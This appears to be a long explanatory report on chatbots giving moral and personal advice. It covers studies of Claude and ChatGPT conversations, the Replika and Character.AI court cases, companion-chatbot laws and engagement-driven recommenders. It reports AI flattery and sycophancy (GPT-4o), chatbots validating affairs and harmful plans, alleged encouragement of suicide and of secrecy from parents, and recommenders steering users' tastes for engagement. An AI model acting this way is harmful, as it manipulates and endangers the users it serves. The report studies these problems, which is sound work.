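All three risks could arise from the cancelled dinner. If Claude assures the woman that her sister is secretly jealous of her, it risks distorting her view of reality. If she keeps asking Claude whether she is a selfish person and accepts each answer, the risk is to her value judgement. If she sends her sister an apology that Claude wrote and that she does not mean, the risk is to her actions.

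These grades measure the potential for a conversation to distort someone's judgement, not whether it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and so has the power to mislead the patient even if the doctor never does. Similarly, a user who asks Claude for moral verdicts every day can be at risk even if those verdicts match her values perfectly.

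The researchers used language models to do the grading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the rest for each kind of distortion. It also graded four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.
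3. Claude Opus 4.5 then described what had happened in the relevant conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions together.
4. A language model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations, so that the researchers could study patterns without exposing anyone's private messages.

To check the model's grades, one person rated a set of English-language conversations, giving 350 ratings across the seven scales. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of that person's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every conversation "moderate" would be within one level whenever the person chose mild, moderate or severe. The test therefore gives little information about how well the model separates mild from moderate, the distinction the main results depend on. In a separate check, the screening step kept almost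 90% of the conversations that should have gone forward.

### Verdicts on other people

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was less common, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

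Moderate cases were more frequent, and their frequency varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. The 8% covers all three kinds of distortion, including cases such as Claude claiming to know what a user's boyfriend was feeling, so it is not the share of relationship conversations in which Claude took over someone's moral judgement.

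Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgement, about one in 190 of the total. Users most often asked for a verdict on someone else, such as a partner, parent or colleague, and Claude commonly judged that person's character. The next most common question was whether the user had acted rightly. In some conversations Claude divided the blame by percentage.

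In one group of conversations about family, users asked whether they were selfish or what they owed a parent, and Claude told them they had done the right thing or owed their relatives nothing. Many then made major decisions based on its answers, such as cutting off contact. In another group, people having affairs asked whether they were justified. Claude described the spouse as emotionally dead or narcissistic and the affair as choosing authenticity, without asking what the user thought about fidelity or how the spouse might see it.

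Nearly all of these users had asked for a moral verdict, and few argued with the one they got. Their conversations tended to stay at the same level of risk, while conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality usually escalated as the user built new claims on each confirmation. The users seeking moral verdicts seem more often to want repeated reassurance about a single situation.

The grading identified cases where Claude gave a verdict confidently and did not help the user work out her own view. Some of these verdicts were presumably correct, but the grading could not show which.

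### Why the study might miss distorted moral judgement

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted a false belief about reality, and these users often acted on it. In 0.018%, they found signs of distorted actions, typically where users regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". They found no actual distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations.

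This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because the method depends on users saying so in the same conversation. The woman might realise a month later that she had been unfair to her sister, but she would have no reason to return to the old chat and say so. She might also never realise, because there may be no event that exposes a borrowed moral judgement in the way that facts can expose a false belief or a bad reaction can quickly show that a message was a mistake. If Claude had gradually changed what she thinks she owes her family, she would judge its advice by her new standards and find it sound.

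The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In this set the classifier evidently did flag some conversations for distorted value judgement, because the paper reports that users rated them well below average. The low ratings make sense, since the signs of distortion often included regret. The flags came from an automated classifier and are not confirmed cases.

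Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had only the potential for distortion, whichever of the three kinds it was. They also did so when they had visibly come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful one. Still, if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

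Companies do not usually train chatbots on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as the full set did, so the reward model steered Claude neither towards such replies nor away from them.

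In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Their rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kinds of people who rate conversations may have changed.

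### From a small rate to a large number

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

0.076% × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, such as when a chatbot confirms that the user's neighbours are spying on them. It does not measure severe moral dependence. For value judgement, the paper gives only a range of 0.01% to 0.076%, which would be between 10,000 and 76,000 conversations a day.

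Both estimates assume that people use other chatbots the way they used Claude during one week in December, and that other chatbots reply the way Claude did. The estimates also count conversations, not people, so one person in a long crisis could account for dozens of them.

Grading errors matter more when a problem is rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would raise 50,000 false alarms in 100 million conversations, about two thirds of the 76,000. A check with 350 ratings is far too small to rule out an error rate that low. The classifier will also have missed real cases, so the true number could be lower or higher. The comparison between topics is more reliable than these totals, because grading errors are unlikely to explain why the rate was at least eight times as high for relationships as for software development.

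### Chatbots as oracles

Cheng, who also led the experiments on flattery and quarrels, studied a milder and much more common behaviour with Lam and colleagues in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026). They looked at people who use a chatbot as an oracle, meaning that they ask it to settle a subjective personal question for them. The team identified four things that people want from such questions. For each, they identified an oracle role and an alternative that leaves more of the thinking to the user.

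| What the user wants | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualiser: what are a few ways to read this text? |
| To judge whether something is right, fair or likely | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: what might make such criticism fair or unfair? |
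| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: plan my evening for me | Strategist: what are some options for this evening? |
| To express themselves to others | Ghost-writer: write a text telling her I can't come | Editor: make my own draft warmer |

The typology describes how people hand over personal judgement in general, and only some of what it covers is moral advice. The evaluator role comes closest. An AI in the decision-maker role might tell someone whether to leave her husband or what her fitness goals should be.

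Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the messages into the eight roles, or into none if they were about something else. On 219 test messages, it agreed with one human annotator 72% of the time and with the other 74%. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, so much of the disagreement comes from messages that fit more than one role.

The researchers applied this method to two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and the researchers kept 60,376 messages that seemed to have a personal element. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, contains 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to chatbots. In both collections, people who wanted to understand or judge something took the oracle approach more than 90% of the time. People took it about 45% of the time when choosing what to do, and a little over half the time when they wanted help expressing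 themselves.

The 90% figure partly reflects how people ordinarily talk. People usually ask a friend "Was I wrong to cancel dinner?" rather than asking for different perspectives on it, and they may want a discussion more than a ruling. The classifier relied on the wording of the message, so it could not distinguish people who wanted to think aloud from people who would accept whatever answer they got.

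Over WildChat's 14 months, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. But interpreter and evaluator requests made up a growing part of personal questions, though the evidence for the rise in evaluator requests weakened when the researchers gave each user equal weight. In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, and people aged 34 and under made more than older people.

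### Four years of messages from 52 people

Public collections mix thousands of users, so an increase may only mean that different people have joined. To follow individuals, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people submit their full ChatGPT or Claude history for automatic labelling and share only the labels. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified because they used AI for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations, and 52 of those completed the study. They had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026.

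Among each person's personal questions, the odds that a question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Someone who made oracle requests in half of her personal questions would have odds of 1. After a year her odds would be 1.4, meaning 58% of her personal questions were oracle requests, and after two years they would be 1.96, or 66%.

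Yet oracle requests did not grow significantly as a share of everything people typed. The donors' total use doubled each year, and much of it was unrelated to personal questions. A person who sent 1,000 messages in one year, 100 of them oracle requests, would typically send about 2,020 the next year, including 227 oracle requests, so the share would rise only from 10% to 11%. Another reason the share stayed flat is that people asked for less ghost-writing. When the researchers left out writing tasks, oracle requests did rise as a share of all messages.

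Whether the increase is worrying depends on which of these figures matters. The number of requests, which rose quickly, is the relevant figure if the danger is how often people let a chatbot settle a personal question. The requests' share of personal questions also rose, and that is the better measure if the concern is people losing the habit of asking for options. Their flat share of all messages mainly shows that people were also using chatbots for many other things. The clearest increases were in interpreter and decision-maker requests, not in evaluator requests, which are the closest to asking for a moral verdict.

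The sample is small and unusual: Americans who used AI heavily for personal matters and were willing to upload years of conversations. The models also improved over those four years, so users might have switched from asking ChatGPT for options to asking it for decisions because its decisions had become better.

### What people believe about their own use

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the roles by how often they thought they used them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. The deliberator role, which involves asking for different perspectives on a question, came second in their own rankings but second to last in their records. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles.

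Some of the gap may exist because people understood the role descriptions differently from how the classifier applied them. But 92% of the donors agreed afterwards that the results accurately reflected their use, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another had noticed leaving decisions to AI under stress and working things out alone again when life returned to normal, which would be intermittent reliance rather than dependence.

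Of the 52 participants, 25 said their use of AI in general was about right and 23 said it was more than they would like. In their written answers, 19 said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, though nobody checked whether they did. The tool had described these requests to them as asking AI to "tell me what to think or do", and the alternative as asking for help to work it out themselves. This unflattering description of oracle requests may have caused some of the discomfort.

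The gap is also a reason to doubt the surveys. If people misjudge what kind of help they ask for, they may also misjudge how often they ask for moral advice. Some may understate how often on purpose, since 9% of Americans, and 18% of those under 30, told YouGov that they had hidden from a partner or relative how much they use AI.

### What leads people to ask for verdicts

The records alone cannot show whether a chatbot's behaviour affects how people use it, so Cheng and colleagues went back to the three-week trial in which people talked to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. They classified 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the participants. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the lower share for the balanced chatbot probably comes from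 how the chatbots behaved.

The difference is small, about one extra oracle request per 100 messages, and it did not grow over the three weeks. Unexpectedly, it also implies that disagreeing with users does not stop them from treating a chatbot as an oracle. The flattering and challenging chatbots had opposite biases, but both took a position on what the user had done, and people may ask for more verdicts when they are already getting them. If so, a company that made its chatbot blunt to stop it flattering users would not reduce oracle requests, but one that had it set out several views might. The trial did not test this explanation directly, though the team later tried to make models' replies less like an oracle's.

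People may also ask AI for decisions that they would not ask of a person. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision they faced, such as one about work or a relationship, with an AI that was labelled as either an AI or another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled as AI and 11.1% of messages to those labelled as human. The researchers had told the AI to act like a person when it was labelled as human, so some of the difference may come from how it replied. But the gap was just as wide in messages that people sent after only one reply (16.9% and 7.9%).

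Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to make an oracle request. A warm view of AI may make people more willing to ask it for a decision, or good experiences with its decisions may have led to the warm view.

### Comparing the two studies

Sharma and colleagues found a problem in a small minority of conversations, while Cheng and colleagues found that people routinely hand over personal judgement. The findings differ mostly because the studies use different thresholds. Cheng and colleagues count "Was I wrong to cancel on my sister?" as an oracle request the first time a user asks it. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, an occasional question like this is mild at most and falls outside the 8%. The user would have to ask for verdicts regularly before the conversation counted as moderate.

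The studies also differed in which parts of the exchange they covered. Sharma and colleagues graded whole conversations, including Claude's replies, but assessed each one separately. If the woman asked for one verdict a day in 30 separate chats, they would see 30 mild conversations and miss the habit. Cheng and colleagues could see such a habit build up over four years, but they classified only her side of it, so an oracle request counted the same whether the chatbot replied with a verdict or a thoughtful question. The Claude study covers a far larger and less selective group of users, while the donated records are better for studying change because they follow the same people.

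Language models sorted the conversations in both studies, and the categories require judgement even from human readers. Both studies found increases over time that they could not fully explain. An increase in the risk or in the requests could reflect growing trust in AI, better models, or a change in who was using the models and for what.

Neither study tracked what users did after their conversations. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that people often act on personal advice from AI, but nobody knows which verdicts in these records led to an apology, a divorce or no action. The studies also did not test whether anyone's moral judgement had declined, and even a person who asked a chatbot for a verdict every week for four years might still judge well without it.

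Cheng and colleagues suggest asking people to label a sample of their own messages with what they wanted and what came of it. This would connect the requests to their consequences, but it would rely on the same self-knowledge that proved unreliable for most of the donors.

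## Case reports, lawsuits and laws on AI companions

Court papers can show what a user did after the chatbot replied, which conversation records leave out. They exist for very few people, nearly always because something terrible happened. They also mix facts that both sides accept with claims that one side hopes to prove. Findings by a judge who has heard the evidence are rarer, and of the four main cases here only the English one has them.

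### A companion and a planned attack

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. The judge then heard six days of psychiatric evidence to decide how ill Chail had been and how responsible he was.

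Chail had created a Replika companion called Sarai on 2 December. Hilliard (2023) describes their messages in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still thought he was a good person. He was asking for a moral verdict, but Hilliard does not record the answer. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

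Sarai had also told Chail, on 11 December, that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. Both this reply and Sarai's encouragement of the attack would fit software that offers comfort without taking into account what the user proposes to do.

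The psychiatrists disagreed more about Chail's diagnosis than about the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did not believe Chail had been psychotic but thought the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

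Neither of them traced the plan to Replika. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail had also bought the crossbow three weeks before he installed the app. By Christmas he believed he was talking through the chatbot to an angel he would join after death. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, and a further five years on licence. Replika's developer was not a party, so the court did not have to decide whether the company was at fault.

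### Lawsuits over three deaths and a killing

The American cases are lawsuits against companies, and the public record consists mostly of allegations. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's account in an *Order* (2025), which treats the allegations as true only to decide whether the case could continue.

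Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and one of them asked him to stay "loyal" and "faithful" to it and to ignore romantic interest from other women. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last messages, he suggested coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so.

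If the quoted messages are accurate, the character told him what he owed it, a moral claim that would make time with real people feel like a betrayal. The therapist could not challenge a relationship that nobody had mentioned. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that she had been unable to read her son's final words because the company called them trade secrets.

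The companies argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims. According to Middle Tennessee State University, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but she let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive that output. She also allowed claims against Google to proceed. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this suit and those of several other families. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, and *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) notes that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. No court has decided whether the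 chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, used ChatGPT rather than a companion app. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. OpenAI denies causing his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

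These accounts are compatible. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and once advise a boy to keep a secret from his mother, and that one reply might matter more. Only the full record could show when the chatbot gave each reply and which ones he acted on.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes allegations that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". If the allegations are true, these false beliefs may have been enough for him to conclude that violence was justified, even if ChatGPT never told him so.

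Adams's estate has sued OpenAI in a California court, arguing that ChatGPT contributed to her killing. Soelberg's estate has sued the company in a federal court, arguing that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to halt the federal case. His ruling was on procedure, not on what ChatGPT did. According to Courthouse News, he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

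The Raine case and the suit by Adams's estate are now grouped with other ChatGPT cases before one San Francisco judge. There were twelve cases when the court coordinated them in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The court has made no findings about what ChatGPT did to any of these users.

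In a newer suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, "often couched with spiritual guidance", and that he delayed treatment until a blood clot nearly blocked his lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* does not report a ruling. If he proves his claim, the case would be an example of a user trusting bad factual advice because it was phrased in the language of his faith.

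### What a case report can show

A well-documented case can show that something is possible and how it might happen. Chail's messages show that a companion on sale to the public would reassure a man about the timing of an assassination. They also suggest some conditions that may have led to this. He was isolated, he treated the companion as an authority on who he was, and it seldom contradicted him. Researchers can recreate these conditions in a scripted test and run it on current products.

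Individual cases cannot show how common the problem is. Suppose 100 million adults use a chatbot, and 14 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, which is close to the American rate. That would be 14,000 deaths a year. If one in ten of those people confided in the chatbot, there would be 1,400 distressing transcripts a year even if it never made anyone worse. Dozens of lawsuits are therefore compatible with the chatbot having a large effect on suicide, a small one or none.

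Court cases are also unrepresentative, because a family needs the messages, a lawyer and a serious enough harm to sue. They leave out people who cut off a blameless sister on a chatbot's advice and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. Within each case, both sides quote the messages that help them.

Researchers also cannot tell from one case what would have happened without the chatbot. Chail already had a plan and a weapon, so he might have gone to Windsor without Sarai. He might equally have gone and not surrendered. Researchers would get better evidence by comparing the records of people who came to harm with those of similar users who did not, provided they could see whole conversations and not just the excerpts in a complaint. Even then, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because a chatbot may reply differently to people who are already deteriorating.

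### When a company changes the adviser

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that affected far more people than any of these cases. Users soon posted examples of the model's replies praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

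OpenAI believed that several changes to training had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the model did well in routine tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

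This real-world case supports the simulations in which training on approval produced flattery, although OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The flattery reached so many users that they noticed it within days. A model that flattered only the most receptive 2% of users might have stayed in use for much longer.

Removing a flattering model can also upset its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying users within days. Some wrote as if they had lost a friend, as Replika users had after earlier changes to that app, while others wanted GPT-4o's writing style back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests are evidence of attachment, but most people who complain about losing a product can still make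 decisions without it.

Character.AI faced the same difficulty with children. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Nolan reports that lawyers for families suing the company worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who depended on its characters. Ending the chats gradually might be kinder, but it would keep those users longer on a product the lawyers considered dangerous.

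### Inquiries and companion laws

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, profit from engagement and protect children and teenagers. The companies included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI. The Commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they required the companies to provide information but not to change their products.

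Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026. By September, twelve states had laws on AI companions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

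| Law | Whom it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | A notice that the companion is an AI, repeated at least every three hours in long conversations; a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | A notice wherever a reasonable person might think the companion human; a published suicide-prevention procedure; for minors, reminders every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content |
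| Most of the other ten state laws | All users, with extra rules for minors | Notices and crisis procedures; for minors, reasonable measures against manipulation and emotional dependency |
| California's legislation of September 2026 | Children | Assessments of a chatbot's risks to children, steps to remove those risks, and independent audits |
| New York's second law, from January 2027 | Under-18s | A ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features |

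The rules on dependency are the most relevant to moral advice. Tobey and colleagues give the example of a companion that discourages a child from seeking help from adults, which is what the Raines allege ChatGPT did. Connecticut's law goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. But these provisions protect minors, and most adults who ask a chatbot about their families get only a notice that it is an AI and a crisis procedure. Experiments have found that people follow moral advice about as readily when they know it comes from an AI, so a notice alone is unlikely to make them think harder.

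Several laws also prohibit chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. These laws would cover the Character.AI character that, in Garcia's account, presented itself as a licensed therapist, but probably not one that claimed to be a wise friend or a prophet, because neither needs a licence. Five states regulate any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others regulate only bots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time. A general chatbot can fall outside this narrower definition even if it gives the same verdict on a family quarrel as a companion bot.

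New York's second law bars companions from pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm or having lewd conversations with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). It also requires companies to check users' ages. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's new package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Time limits may reduce compulsive use, but a child can still accept a bad moral verdict in a short session.

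Existing consumer law may cover adults. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They are best read as one set of allegations rather than the results of eight independent investigations.

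### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children and does not depend on whether a product counts as a companion. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
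3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether the ban covers systems that manipulate without anyone having planned it. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban broadly, so a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback can fall under it even if the provider did not intend it to manipulate anyone. The guidelines do not bind courts, which may read the word more narrowly.

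If an AI companion calls a user's friend "toxic" after the friend criticises the app, a regulator would have to show that the remark was a manipulative technique and not a clumsy opinion, that the user would otherwise have kept the friend, and that losing her was a significant harm. Individual cases rarely show what the user would otherwise have done, but a regulator with access to the company's experiments might establish this for users on average.

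Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness alone is not listed. Neither ban applies when a user freely lets an honest chatbot make all her moral decisions. She may be dependent and losing practice at judging for herself, but nobody has manipulated her. A law that stopped her from asking would restrict the autonomy it was meant to protect.

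### Selling the conversations

Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its platform for sale, together with users' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the auction was set for 1 December and that the data included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The only publicly named bidder, according to the same article, was formed one day before it was selected. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users' data. They objected partly because the company had promised never to sell it.

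People who confide in an AI companion reveal whom they resent, what they feel guilty about and which reassurances work on them. A company that bought the service could use records of these conversations to keep a character consistent, or to work out how to influence the user. Users who trusted the old company would have no say in who bought it, and those most attached to a character would find it hardest to leave.

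## Recommendation systems as moral influence

A feed can influence how the woman who cancelled dinner judges her sister without stating a judgement, because it selects which wrongs she sees. Likes and shares also show her which reactions win approval, and condemnation may win more than patience. Her taps and replies affect what the feed selects next, so reacting angrily to one post can bring her more posts that anger her.

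### Ranking by predicted engagement

Engagement is anything users do in response to a post, such as liking it, sharing it or lingering on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter, now X, used it in April 2023. The software predicted whether a user would respond to a post in any of ten ways, including reposting it, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. A common way to turn such predictions into a ranking is a weighted sum:

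score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed ranks posts by a score in which a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post about two sisters making up has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post denouncing a selfish sister has a 6% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36. The denunciation ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. A reply counts for 10 whether it agrees with the post or calls its author unfair.

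### How a system can gain by changing its user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) sets out a general theory of software whose reward depends on what its user does. The software chooses an action, such as recommending a video, and the user's response, clicking or leaving, determines the reward. The software then updates its predictions and chooses again. In the simplest version, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. If the system earns one point per click, it recommends the video the user is most likely to click on.

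A recommendation system can influence users by offering something they want, exploiting a mental shortcut such as the pull of social pressure, deceiving them with a misleading headline, or making them watch an advertisement first. If the system's goal matches the user's, they cooperate. The further their goals diverge, the more the system gains by steering the user away from what would benefit them. Burr and colleagues argue that a system that learns from clicks could steer users toward compulsive use, and could also change what they believe.

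Users' tastes can change too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content is available for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximises long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving users towards those tastes.

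In this invented example, one feed matches what the woman already likes and the other contains angry posts about families:

| | Expected clicks, first period | Expected clicks, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A: posts that suit her present taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feed B: angry posts about families | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Feed B does better in the second period because the first period has changed her taste. A system that looks one step ahead picks A, by 0.5 to 0.4, while one that looks two steps ahead picks B, by 1.1 to 1.0. The second system would still pick B if it counted later clicks for less than immediate ones, as long as they counted for more than half as much.

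To do this, the system only has to learn that people who see feed B first click more afterwards. It needs no concept of taste or family. The numbers would look the same if feed B had been about gardening and she had discovered a hobby she loved, so they cannot show whether the change was good for her.

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to compare a recommendation system that looked one step ahead with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. To detect unwanted changes in taste, they measured how well the recommended items would have suited each user's original tastes and the tastes that user would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained a third system that was rewarded for scoring well on both measures as well as for engagement.

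| System | Engagement | Fit with original tastes | Fit with tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the two extra measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, largely by shifting users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable. Adding the two measures prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The one-step system also shifted users' tastes, though less strongly, so a system can do this without planning ahead.

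The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a system to change people's tastes, but the researchers deliberately designed it so that doing so would be rewarded. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens on real platforms. Random recommendations are also only a rough stand-in for how someone's tastes would develop without a recommendation system, because people do not normally encounter ideas at random.

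### Rewards for moral outrage

Other users' approval can change how people express moral judgements. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger dragged off an overbooked plane by staff. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

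When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets the next day. The effect is small, but it could build up over years of posting, and politicians with many followers can receive far more than double their usual feedback.

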